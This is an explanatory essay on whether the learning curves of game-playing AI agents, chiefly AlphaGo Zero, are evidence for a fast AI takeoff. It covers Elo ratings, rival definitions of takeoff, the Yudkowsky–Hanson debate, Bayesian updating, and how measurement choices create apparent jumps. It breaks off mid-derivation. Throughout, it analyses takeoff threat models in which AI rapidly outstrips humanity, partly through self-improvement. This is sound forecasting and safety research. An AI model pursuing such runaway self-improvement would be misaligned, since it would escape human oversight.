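# What the learning curves of narrow AI agents can and cannot tell us about takeoff speed

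## Learning curves, capability trends and takeoff speed

A learning curve plots one AI agent's performance over a single continuous training run, from untrained system to finished one. For agents that learn board games, the curve often starts flat, climbs steeply past the best human players, then levels off. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI will go from roughly human-level general ability to far beyond it. Some people, including the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo, have cited game-playing agents as a reason to expect a fast takeoff.

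Takeoff speed affects how people should prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that in a gradual takeoff, researchers could test systems slightly below human level and governments would have time to react. In a sudden takeoff, safety work can help only if it is ready before the system exists.

### How a game-playing agent learns

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent on the outcomes of its own actions, without showing it the right move. The agent acts and receives a reward (in a board game, usually +1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and a training procedure makes actions that led to reward more likely. In self-play, the agent plays against a copy or an earlier version of itself, so its opponent improves as the agent improves.

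The best-known self-play method is AlphaZero, which grew out of the AI company DeepMind's work on the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals, by four games to one. According to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2026), Go programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years, and specialists had thought grandmaster play was at least ten years away. AlphaGo had started by imitating human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then applied a slightly more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

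The method centres on a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. The parameters and the play both start out random. Training then proceeds in a repeated loop.

1. Before each move, a tree search looks ahead. AlphaZero runs 800 simulated lines of play per move during training, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves that the search has so far seldom tried.
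2. The program counts how often the search chose each move and turns the counts into a new set of probabilities. These usually pick much stronger moves than the network's first guesses, because some looking ahead has gone into them.
3. The program plays out a whole game against itself in this way and records who won.
4. The training procedure nudges the parameters so that the network's first guesses come closer to the search's probabilities, and its forecasts closer to the actual results.

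In symbols, step 4 reduces the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's forecast and z is the actual result, so the first term is the forecasting error. The second term shrinks as the network's move probabilities p approach the search's probabilities π. The last term discourages large parameters θ, and the constant c sets how strongly. A better network makes the next search stronger, the stronger search produces better games, and those games train the next network.

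The loop can run very fast in wall-clock time. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours, but it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games in parallel. One such chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many games.

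### Elo ratings

To say that one program "overtook" another, researchers need a scale of playing strength. The usual one is the Elo rating, which comes from human chess. Each player has a number R, and the gap between two numbers predicts how often each player wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Take the tournament at the end of the AlphaGo Zero paper. A version that had trained for 40 days came out at 5,185, and AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games, at 4,858. The gap is 327 points. Dividing by 400 gives about 0.82, 10 to the power −0.82 is about 0.15, and 1/1.15 is 0.87. So AlphaGo Zero should have won about 87% of games. When Silver and colleagues played the two against each other in a separate match with more thinking time, it won 89 out of 100. (The AlphaZero paper prints the formula with e where the usual version has 10. That would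 change the predictions a lot: a 200-point gap would mean a 62% chance of winning, against 76% with base 10.)

Only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes no predictions, so a rating of 5,185 means nothing without a reference point. The formula also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C even more often. This assumption fails in games like rock-paper-scissors, where Elo ratings are useless.

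### Three plots that look alike

Writers on AI progress draw at least three kinds of graph that show skill rising. The board game Hex illustrates how they differ. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Larger boards make the game harder. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero to train about 200 Hex agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had the snapshots play one another.

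A learning curve shows how one of those agents improves during training. The horizontal axis shows the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used so far, and every point is the same agent at a different stage of training. Jones found that each curve was roughly S-shaped, rising from random play to a plateau. On the 9×9 board, the quickest agent took about three hours on a single graphics card to reach near-perfect play.

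The compute frontier for a board size is the best rating that any run reached at each amount of compute. Neighbouring points may belong to different agents with networks of different sizes, so the frontier shows the rating attainable with a given amount of compute rather than how any one agent improved during training. In Hex, the frontier is also flat, then steep, then flat. On the steep part, ten times the compute raised the rating by about 500 Elo points, and an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. The flat top is perfect play, which no agent can exceed.

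A cross-model trend for Hex would plot the best program anyone had built by each calendar year. Hex dates from 1942, and researchers have long worked on programs for it, but Jones notes that computers passed human level on large boards only in 2020. Those decades are not directly comparable with the three hours for 9×9, because large boards are harder. Unlike a learning curve, a cross-model trend also includes the time people spent thinking up new methods, writing code and buying hardware, and any years when they lost interest.

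Learning curves and capability trends are easy to confuse because they often appear side by side. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), includes a line chart of one agent's rating over 40 days and, further down, a bar chart of successive Go programs. Both rise to about the same height, but the whole 40-day curve in the first chart corresponds to only the last bar in the second. The earlier bars include the AlphaGo that beat the European champion in October 2015, which was rated 3,144 in the later tournament. DeepMind took about two years to get from that version to AlphaGo Zero, which was rated 5,185.

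### What people mean by takeoff speed

Definitions of takeoff speed differ on when takeoff begins and ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, points out that people generally don't make clear what would count as takeoff having happened.

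Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed based on economic output. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. So even a slow takeoff, by Christiano's definition, involves growth far faster than any in history before output first doubles in a single year.

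A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test can still be dramatic. A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with a simple model in which AI can do exactly what people do, total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of human output, or a little over 1%. Total output roughly doubled over those four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet over the full five years, AI's share of the economy rises from about 1% to three quarters.

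Tom Davidson measures takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them as well as a human professional. An AI that could do a task counts even if no firm has deployed it, whereas world output changes only once someone puts the AI to work. Astral Codex Ten reports that Yudkowsky makes roughly this objection to Christiano's test. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the road for years after they work, and the progress would not show up in growth figures.

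Ngo defines takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in all areas. This is close to what people usually mean by takeoff, but it starts roughly where Davidson's period ends. Someone could consistently expect takeoff to last five years on Davidson's definition and three months on Ngo's, so two people who each quote one of these figures may not disagree.

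### Fast and discontinuous

People also confuse "fast" with "discontinuous". AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure well above its past trend, and measures its size by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large.

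Chess computers are a convenient case because their ratings go back so far. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) charts them from 1985 to 2023. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Progress was regular, with one notable exception, a four-year jump in 2008. An earlier AI Impacts piece reported a jump of slightly more than five years in 2007. If these are the same event, as seems likely, the difference is a reason for caution, because the size of a jump depends on which line the analyst draws through the earlier points, and AI Impacts chooses that line by judgment.

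A discontinuity is measured in years of progress at the previous rate, so the same jump is a smaller discontinuity in a faster-moving field. If the best program in some game has been gaining 50 Elo points a year and a new one arrives 200 points ahead, that is a four-year discontinuity. If the best program had been gaining 400 points a year, eight times as fast, the same step would be half a year of ordinary progress.

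AI Impacts observes that a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI could likewise go very fast without strictly being a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little quicker than the one before. The distinction matters to forecasters, even if people living through the change might not care about it, because a steep but smooth trend gives some warning to anyone plotting it, while a break in the trend gives none. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on LessWrong, treats a discontinuous takeoff and a fast, continuous one as separate scenarios with different practical consequences. Another essay there, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, recommends replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", arguing that the older terms conflate how even progress is with how soon it comes.

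On this definition, a learning curve cannot show a discontinuity by itself, however steep it is. AI Impacts' measure requires a record of earlier progress over calendar time, and a learning curve covers only one agent's training. The finished agent can still be discontinuous with the systems that came before it. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play in a few days, but judging whether it broke the trend in computer Go would require comparing it with AlphaGo Master and earlier programs.

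A forecaster can use three kinds of plot: a learning curve, a compute frontier and a cross-model trend. All three can be drawn from data on the same board game. There are also three definitions of takeoff speed. Christiano's concerns the growth of the world economy, Davidson's concerns the spread of AI across the range of cognitive tasks, and Ngo's concerns the distance between human level and superintelligence. Which of the plots, if any, bears on which definition?

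## The argument from game-playing agents to a fast takeoff

This debate centres on AlphaGo Zero's learning curve. DeepMind trained the program twice, and people usually quote the shorter run, which lasted about three days. In that time the program played 4.9 million games against itself, searching 1,600 lines of play in about 0.4 seconds per move. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far. The new version was used to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of them, which protected the training data from a bad update.

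Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero learned smoothly, without the oscillation or forgetting that earlier research on self-play had led people to expect. They also published games from different stages of training. After 3 hours the program captured stones greedily, as a human beginner does. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. After 70 hours it was fighting several battles at once, and one game against itself ended in a win by half a point. Unlike human beginners, who learn early about ladders (capturing sequences that can run right across the board), AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

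DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had played Lee Sedol, about 33 hours after it had been playing like a beginner. At 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) put the three-day program's rating above 4,000 and that of Ke Jie, then the best human player, at about 3,700. If the two ratings are comparable, a 300-point gap implies that the program would win about 85% of games against Ke.

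The rating of 5,185 came from a separate 40-day run, which started again from random play and used a larger network and 29 million games. A line from 4,000 on day 3 to 5,185 on day 40 therefore connects the ratings of two different agents.

The three-day training time also depended on how many machines DeepMind used. In the lecture slides *AlphaZero Results*, McAllester (2020) calculates that the run fit about eight years of Go thinking time into three days by playing roughly a thousand games in parallel. The four specialised chips that people often mention ran the finished program in matches. Updating the network during training took 64 graphics processors and 19 additional servers, not counting the machines that played the games.

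Whether AlphaGo Zero learned from little experience depends on the comparison. A LessWrong commenter estimated that people have played about five trillion games of Go, a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero played. But the commenter also estimated that a serious player plays about 44,000 games in a lifetime, so AlphaGo Zero needed more than a hundred lifetimes of games. Another commenter objected to measuring experience in games, since strong players also learn a great deal by solving set problems and going over positions with each other.

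### Three versions of the argument

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing about takeoff since 2008, in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed about whether a single AI system could "foom", or improve so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson doubted it, partly because of the career of the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but the team never pulled far ahead of anyone. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

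Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence against this picture. The program used none of the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries, yet it was stronger and simpler than its predecessors. One laboratory had built it without specialised components from other companies. Yudkowsky also stressed that within two years Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to being so far ahead that nobody bothered to compete. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

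Self-improvement matters here because most of Yudkowsky's 2008 case rested on it. An AI that could redesign itself would produce a better designer, which could redesign itself again. AlphaGo Zero does not redesign itself, since training changes its parameters but people at DeepMind designed the learning procedure. The argument is that if progress can be this fast without self-redesign, it could hardly be slower with it. Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but argued that if even general AI is going to advance slowly, one domain at a time, with help from a large market of suppliers, then a system without that generality should not have advanced like this.

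Ngo gave a shorter version in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), based on three systems: AlphaGo, AlphaStar (DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II) and OpenAI Five (OpenAI's team of agents for the game Dota 2). Ngo wrote that each improved rapidly from top amateur level to superhuman performance after a long period of development, and that this is some evidence that the period between human-level AI and superintelligence will be short. "Superhuman" overstates AlphaStar's performance, since it reached grandmaster rank but did not clearly overtake the best professionals. Ngo also offered other kinds of evidence, including the few million years in which human intelligence diverged from that of chimpanzees.

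The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, still uses the three-day figure. *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's introduction to AI as an extinction threat, cites it as an example of a wider pattern, in which computers usually end up far better than people at a computational task once people find a way to automate it. According to MIRI, AI systems spent "little or no time" at the level of top professionals in board games and in predicting the shapes of proteins before surpassing them.

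These versions do not all measure the same thing. Yudkowsky's two years cover a series of programs and the design work between them. MIRI gives a year for much the same change, from programs that had never beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to programs that never lost to the best. Ngo starts counting only after the long development period. Only the three-day figure comes from a learning curve, and it leaves out the time DeepMind spent inventing the method.

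### Hanson's reply

Hanson had answered Yudkowsky on Facebook and wrote the answer up after Yudkowsky reposted the argument. It begins with a concession, that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's. What Hanson disputes is that the abilities of one system could outgrow those of the whole rest of the world, over a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy. AI has often made quick progress in narrow domains. Averaged over all domains, Hanson held, progress had been slow, and at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. (That estimate extrapolated from progress up to 2017, before general-purpose language models.)

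Hanson then groups AlphaGo Zero with the many simple, general tools in computer science that beat people at particular jobs. Sorting algorithms put lists in order better than any person can, and linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, makes better predictions than people do in many settings. Nobody thinks that sorting algorithms brought general AI close. Hanson considers AlphaGo Zero a good tool, but doubts that it is the last one needed for general AI, or anywhere near the last.

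In Hanson's view, most real problems need combinations of simple tools so complicated that managing them becomes the main difficulty. A clever design can matter enormously in one simple tool but much less in a large system full of detail. Hanson accepts that it is possible that a few obvious combinations of simple tools will eventually do nearly everything, in which case the team that finds the last tool might "foom". He disagrees with this view but admits that neither side can easily prove the other wrong. Better evidence would come from examining the complexity of strong, broad systems, such as the human brain and, once they exist, general AI systems.

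Yudkowsky's original post anticipated roughly this defence. Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice, but a critic might say that the wider world contains many facts that are very hard to learn, even for an AI that gets through centuries of human-style learning in three days. Yudkowsky called this a new "world-wrecking assumption", meaning that the world ends if people rely on it and it is false. He proposed writing it down and watching for signs that it was wrong.

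This doesn't fully answer Hanson's reply. The assumption Yudkowsky describes is about how difficult it is to learn facts, while Hanson's point is about how many parts a broadly capable system needs. Both could be false, but disproving each would take different evidence. The warning about stakes is also a reason to prepare for a fast takeoff, not to expect one. A forecaster can give fast takeoff a probability of 10% and still consider it the most important case to plan for.

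Hanson's position can be tested against evidence in one place. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. The AlphaGo Zero paper contains two. When Silver and colleagues compared network designs on the same fixed set of games, switching to a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added about another 600. These gains are large, but they are inside one simple tool, where Hanson already expects design to matter.

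Language models are closer to the evidence Hanson asked for. About three years later, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of it now applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early general-purpose language models. A simple, standard design with a lot of compute was beating many specialised algorithms without extra training for each task, although GPT-3 still fell short of the best specialised systems on many tasks. A system that handles many tasks with one simple design is much better evidence against Hanson's view of complexity than a Go program, but it doesn't show how fast such systems will improve.

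### The premises

None of these writers states every step of the argument from the Go curve to a fast takeoff. With the missing steps added, it has four premises.

1. The curve measures ability. The steep rise is a real gain in skill, and would not disappear if someone measured skill another way.
2. Speed within a training run carries over to speed between systems. If one agent can cross the human range in days, then successive AI systems can too.
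3. One task stands for many. What happened in Go will happen across the broad range of tasks that people do.
4. Nothing that would slow general AI is missing from the game. Any bottleneck that general AI will face was already present in Go, and the program got past it.

From these it follows that AI will go from human level to far beyond it very quickly.

The curve most strongly supports the premise about ability, since AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against a program that had beaten a champion. It is less clear whether AlphaGo Zero improved as suddenly as the curve suggests, and the answer depends on the scale.

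The premise about speed within a run matters most to arguments that rely on the three-day figure. AlphaGo Zero's training continued from its second day to its third with the same method and machines, whereas work on the next AI system starts with people deciding what to build. An argument from Yudkowsky's two-year figure depends much less on this premise, because that figure compares successive systems, but it does depend on whether AlphaGo was ahead of the earlier trend in computer Go.

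Hanson bases his whole reply on rejecting the premise that one task, Go, can stand for many. AlphaZero provides some evidence for that premise. Soon after AlphaGo Zero appeared, one commenter under Yudkowsky's post predicted that the method should work on chess with almost no changes, and another gave detailed reasons for doubt. Within two months, AlphaZero succeeded at chess, which proved the first commenter right and showed that the method was more general than the sceptic expected. However, each trained network still played only one game, so the result showed that the same method could work on several games, not that skill at Go transferred to chess.

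Go also lacks several things that could slow down general AI. The first of those commenters listed the features that make it convenient for a learning program: the board is finite, both players can see everything, chance plays no part, and the rules determine exactly who has won. Silver and colleagues add that AlphaGo Zero has perfect knowledge of the rules, which it uses to work out the position any sequence of moves will lead to. It can therefore test an idea millions of times using only computation. A program that designs drugs has no complete set of rules for the human body, so at some point somebody has to run a trial and wait. Another commenter pointed out that most of what anyone knows about China comes from other people, while everything a Go player needs to know follows from the board and the rules.

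The last premise is the hardest to establish from games because it fails if even one such bottleneck matters. It could still be true for some kinds of work. Proving theorems in a form that a computer can check, for example, has clear rules and a clear test of success, so it resembles Go much more than drug trials do. If AI research turned out to be mostly like that, the bottlenecks missing from games would matter less to takeoff.

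### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People draw two conclusions from AlphaGo Zero. The weak one is that human level is not a natural stopping point for AI. The strong one is that takeoff, in Ngo's sense, will take days or months.

The weak conclusion needs much less. If something about human-level play made further progress especially hard, the rating should have stalled near the level of the best professionals, and it did not. The network that learned only from human games ended up weaker, and Silver and colleagues suggest that human data can impose a ceiling on systems that learn by imitation. But a system that starts by imitating people can still surpass them. AlphaGo Master learned first from human games and then from self-play, and it ended up well beyond the top professionals.

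Human level was not a ceiling in Go, but a forecaster needs some reason to think the same is true of general ability. MIRI gives reasons that have nothing to do with games. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power to an AI is easier than evolving a bigger skull. These reasons don't depend on how quickly AlphaGo Zero passed human level, which would be no more of a ceiling if the program had taken ten years to pass Lee Sedol.

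The strong conclusion needs all four premises. A forecaster who gives each premise a 70% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, should give all four together a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, chance of being true. Even if the argument fails, fast takeoff could happen for other reasons. In a single passage, MIRI denies in the heading that there is a ceiling at human level, then adds in the text the stronger claim that human-level generality is "likely to quickly result in" superintelligence. MIRI doesn't specify how many days or months "quickly" means, and much of its support for this claim comes from hardware and AI self-improvement.

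### When a curve counts as evidence

A forecaster may be unsure about every premise and still want to know how far a curve like this should move a prediction. There is a simple test. A curve is evidence about takeoff speed only if fast takeoff and gradual takeoff predict different curves. In symbols,

odds after = odds before × P(curve | fast) / P(curve | gradual)

"Odds" means the odds of a fast takeoff against a gradual one, and P(curve | fast) is the probability of seeing such a curve if takeoff will be fast. The fraction is the likelihood ratio.

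Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds on a fast takeoff and then sees an S-curve in a self-play agent's learning. Someone who believes in fast takeoff would expect that curve with a probability of, say, 0.90. Someone who believes in gradual takeoff would find it nearly as likely, say 0.85, because the agent starts from random moves and has a long way to rise, has unlimited practice against an opponent of its own strength, and must eventually level off because nobody can play better than perfectly. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so the probability of a fast takeoff rises from 50% to a little over 51%.

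The starting probability hardly affects the size of the update. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano, who expects a gradual takeoff, gives a fast one about a one-third chance. The same likelihood ratio would raise that to just under 35%. To move someone from even odds to 3 to 1 in favor of a fast takeoff, the curve would have to be three times as likely under fast takeoff as under gradual takeoff, for example 0.90 against 0.30. It is hard to see which gradualist belief would make an S-curve in Go so unlikely.

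More curves of the same kind add little evidence. Ten independent curves, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would move even odds to about 1.8 to 1. But AlphaZero's curves for chess, shogi and Go come from one method applied to three board games with clear rules. Once a forecaster has seen one of them, the other two are less surprising whether takeoff is fast or slow, so multiplying the ratios counts much of the same evidence more than once.

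The test also shows why Yudkowsky's case is better than the S-curve alone would suggest. Hanson's view in 2008 seemed to predict that systems like AlphaGo Zero would need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts to perform well. A forecaster who thinks such a simple Go champion was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Hanson's should double the odds of Yudkowsky's view relative to Hanson's. Hanson would say that the likelihood ratio is close to 1, because simple tools had been beating people at particular tasks for decades. They disagree about what Hanson's view predicted, which a steeper curve wouldn't settle.

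Neither of them had written down a probability for this result beforehand, so it is easy to decide afterwards that one's own view predicted it. Yudkowsky admits that he too would have lost a bet against the speed of AlphaGo's gains. A surprising result can still favor one view over the other. If it had a probability of 0.2 under one view and 0.1 under the other, it doubles the odds in favor of the first, just as it would if the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.4.

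Hanson raised a further difficulty in the discussion of the reply. If a large terrorist attack is weak evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, then every day without one is weak evidence that they are not. Someone who updates only on the attacks will become steadily more alarmed even if the rate never changes. Similarly, a forecaster who counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence should also count the games and practical tasks on which researchers made slow progress in those same years, even though slow progress is rarely publicized.

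## Telling real jumps from effects of measurement

The argument from AlphaGo Zero relies on the steep part of a learning curve being a real and rapid gain in skill. But a curve can also be steep because of its axes or scoring rule, in which case the same training run would look gradual if it were plotted or scored differently.

### The time axis

Grokking is a favourite example of sudden learning. A neural network memorises its training examples but does no better than chance on new ones until, well after most people would have stopped training, it learns the general rule. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported this in small networks of about 400,000 parameters that filled in tables of arithmetic. In the best-known case, a network learned division modulo 97 (where numbers wrap round at 97, as hours do at 12) from half of the possible equations. It got nearly all of those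 right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, its accuracy stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near one million.

The published plot of grokking has a logarithmic time axis, so each tenfold increase in training steps takes up the same width. The stretch from 100,000 steps to a million is no wider than the stretch from 10 to 100, though it contains 90% of the training. The machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope objected that this makes a gradual change look sudden, in response to an argument that cited grokking as evidence for abrupt takeoff. Pope reads the plot as showing that generalisation begins about 3% of the way through training. Even if it begins at 100,000 steps, the climb to near-perfect accuracy took about nine times as long as the training before it.

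A steady rise would look just as dramatic on this axis. Suppose accuracy grows by one percentage point every 10,000 steps, so that it is 1% after 10,000 steps, 10% after 100,000 and 100% after a million. On a logarithmic axis that starts at one step, the line stays at or below 1% for the first two thirds of the width and makes 90% of its rise in the last sixth.

If developers multiply their training compute by ten every few years, equal distances on a logarithmic compute axis represent roughly equal periods of calendar time. But within one training run, steps usually come at a fairly constant rate, so a linear axis better shows how long a change took.

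The delay between memorising and generalising is real and remains when the plot is redrawn, but Power and colleagues chose settings that lengthen it. For this plot they switched off weight decay, a standard technique for keeping parameters small, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. They also found long delays mainly when the network had barely enough examples. On another task, when the network had 25–30% of the equations, removing another 1% lengthened the typical delay by 40–50%. With plenty of examples, accuracy on seen and unseen equations tended to rise together.

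### All-or-nothing scores

Suppose a task has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, the agent completes the task with probability p²⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | about 1 in a million |
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

An agent that improves from 0.50 to 0.80 has learned a great deal, but its score on the whole task hardly moves. Between 0.90 and 0.99 the score leaps by 70 percentage points. Someone who has only the whole-task scores can undo the effect by taking the twentieth root. (The last improvement isn't small on the per-step scale either, since the agent makes a tenth as many mistakes.)

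Any pass mark can have this effect. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of an underlying score that rises with the logarithm of model size. If a benchmark records only whether the score is above a threshold, its result jumps from 0 to 1 at one model size, even though the underlying score rises smoothly.

A win rate against a fixed opponent behaves similarly. An agent that gains 100 Elo points an hour wins 9% of games when it is 400 points behind its opponent, and 91% eight hours later. DeepMind plotted AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating against hours of training, so neither this effect nor a logarithmic axis explains the curve's steepness.

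Even without a pass mark, a score can also rise unevenly with skill. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a shooting game that awards one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end of the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. Its learning curve can therefore steepen without a sudden gain in skill.

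Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with intrinsic performance, the least compute with which any network in the same family reaches that score. Measured this way, the uneven learning curves became regular and fit a simple formula, except during an initial period of training. Part of this regularity comes from the definition. Performance on the compute frontier now equals the compute spent, so the frontier has to be a straight line. The empirical finding is that the curves for individual network sizes became regular too.

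### Averages and chosen runs

Averaging several runs can hide jumps. If ten agents each jump suddenly from 0 to 100 points, the first after one hour of training, the second after two hours and so on, their average climbs by ten points an hour, although no agent improved gradually. Publishing a single run can exaggerate jumps, because a researcher can choose the most dramatic one.

Each training run starts from a random seed, a number that fixes the network's initial parameters and the order of its examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks of various sizes from hundreds of seeds. In one task, the networks were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that did well and one that failed. As size increased, the share of successful networks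 generally grew gradually, and average accuracy rose fairly smoothly. The most common result, however, switched from failure to success at a particular size.

In a similar counting task, Zhao and colleagues picked the seed whose results jumped most sharply with model size and the seed whose results were closest to a straight line. Both seeds used the same data and settings. A researcher who had run only one of them could have published a plot of sudden emergence or of steady progress, depending on which seed it was, and neither plot would have been typical of all the runs.

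All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the clusters, because both remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-answer scoring with a continuous measure of error based on the network's worst prediction within each answer. These plots compare separately trained networks of different sizes, but averaging has the same effect on learning curves.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have debated most of these problems for language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. This would be a safety problem, because a developer might discover a dangerous ability only after training the model that has it.

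In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that these jumps might be a "mirage". *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics make abilities seem to emerge, while linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable changes. In one of their examples, the accuracy of the GPT-3 family of models appeared to improve sharply on problems with longer answers. This example works like the 20-step calculation, with each character of the answer as a step.

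Later work found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two sets of multiple-choice questions during training. It measured accuracy and two continuous metrics, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score, which averages the squared errors in the probabilities. All three began to improve only once the model's training loss, its error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level. This is good evidence of a threshold, but it doesn't settle how fast models improve after crossing it.

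The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists arithmetic and translation tasks on which it says Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation fails. It also objects to the numerical test for emergence, because four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not show emergence under that test, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

Zhao and colleagues think both sides missed the role of chance. They took a language model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset its last layers 80 times, and retrained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, some still scored near zero while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. The split at 10% persisted under a continuous measure, so the copies really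 did differ. But the low-scoring copies had failed to learn the answer format, so the jump was in a fairly modest skill.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a jump that came from how people used the models: general-purpose models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step. The report concludes that particular abilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. Many abrupt gains at different times can add up to a smooth total. Researchers still disagree, according to the report, about how unpredictable particular abilities are. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a metric can create a jump, but the later experiments are hard to reconcile with the idea that metrics create every jump.

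### How a fixed learning rule produces a real jump

A very simple learning agent can improve suddenly without any trick of measurement. Suppose an agent chooses between a good strategy, which earns a reward of 1, and a bad one, which earns 0. It has one adjustable parameter for each, a for the good strategy and b for the bad one. A standard function called the softmax turns these into the probability p of choosing the good strategy:

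p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The expected reward is simply p. Policy-gradient learning, a common form of RL, changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on expected reward. A small increase in a raises p at the rate p(1 − p), and a small increase in b lowers it at the same rate. Over time, then,

da/dt = p(1 − p) and db/dt = −p(1 − p)

The total change in p is the change in each parameter multiplied by that parameter's effect on p:

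dp/dt = p(1 − p) × p(1 − p) + [−p(1 − p)] × [−p(1 − p)] = 2p²(1 − p)²

This is the one-choice case of a system that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analyse in *Ray Interference*. Integrating it gives the time to go from one probability to another:

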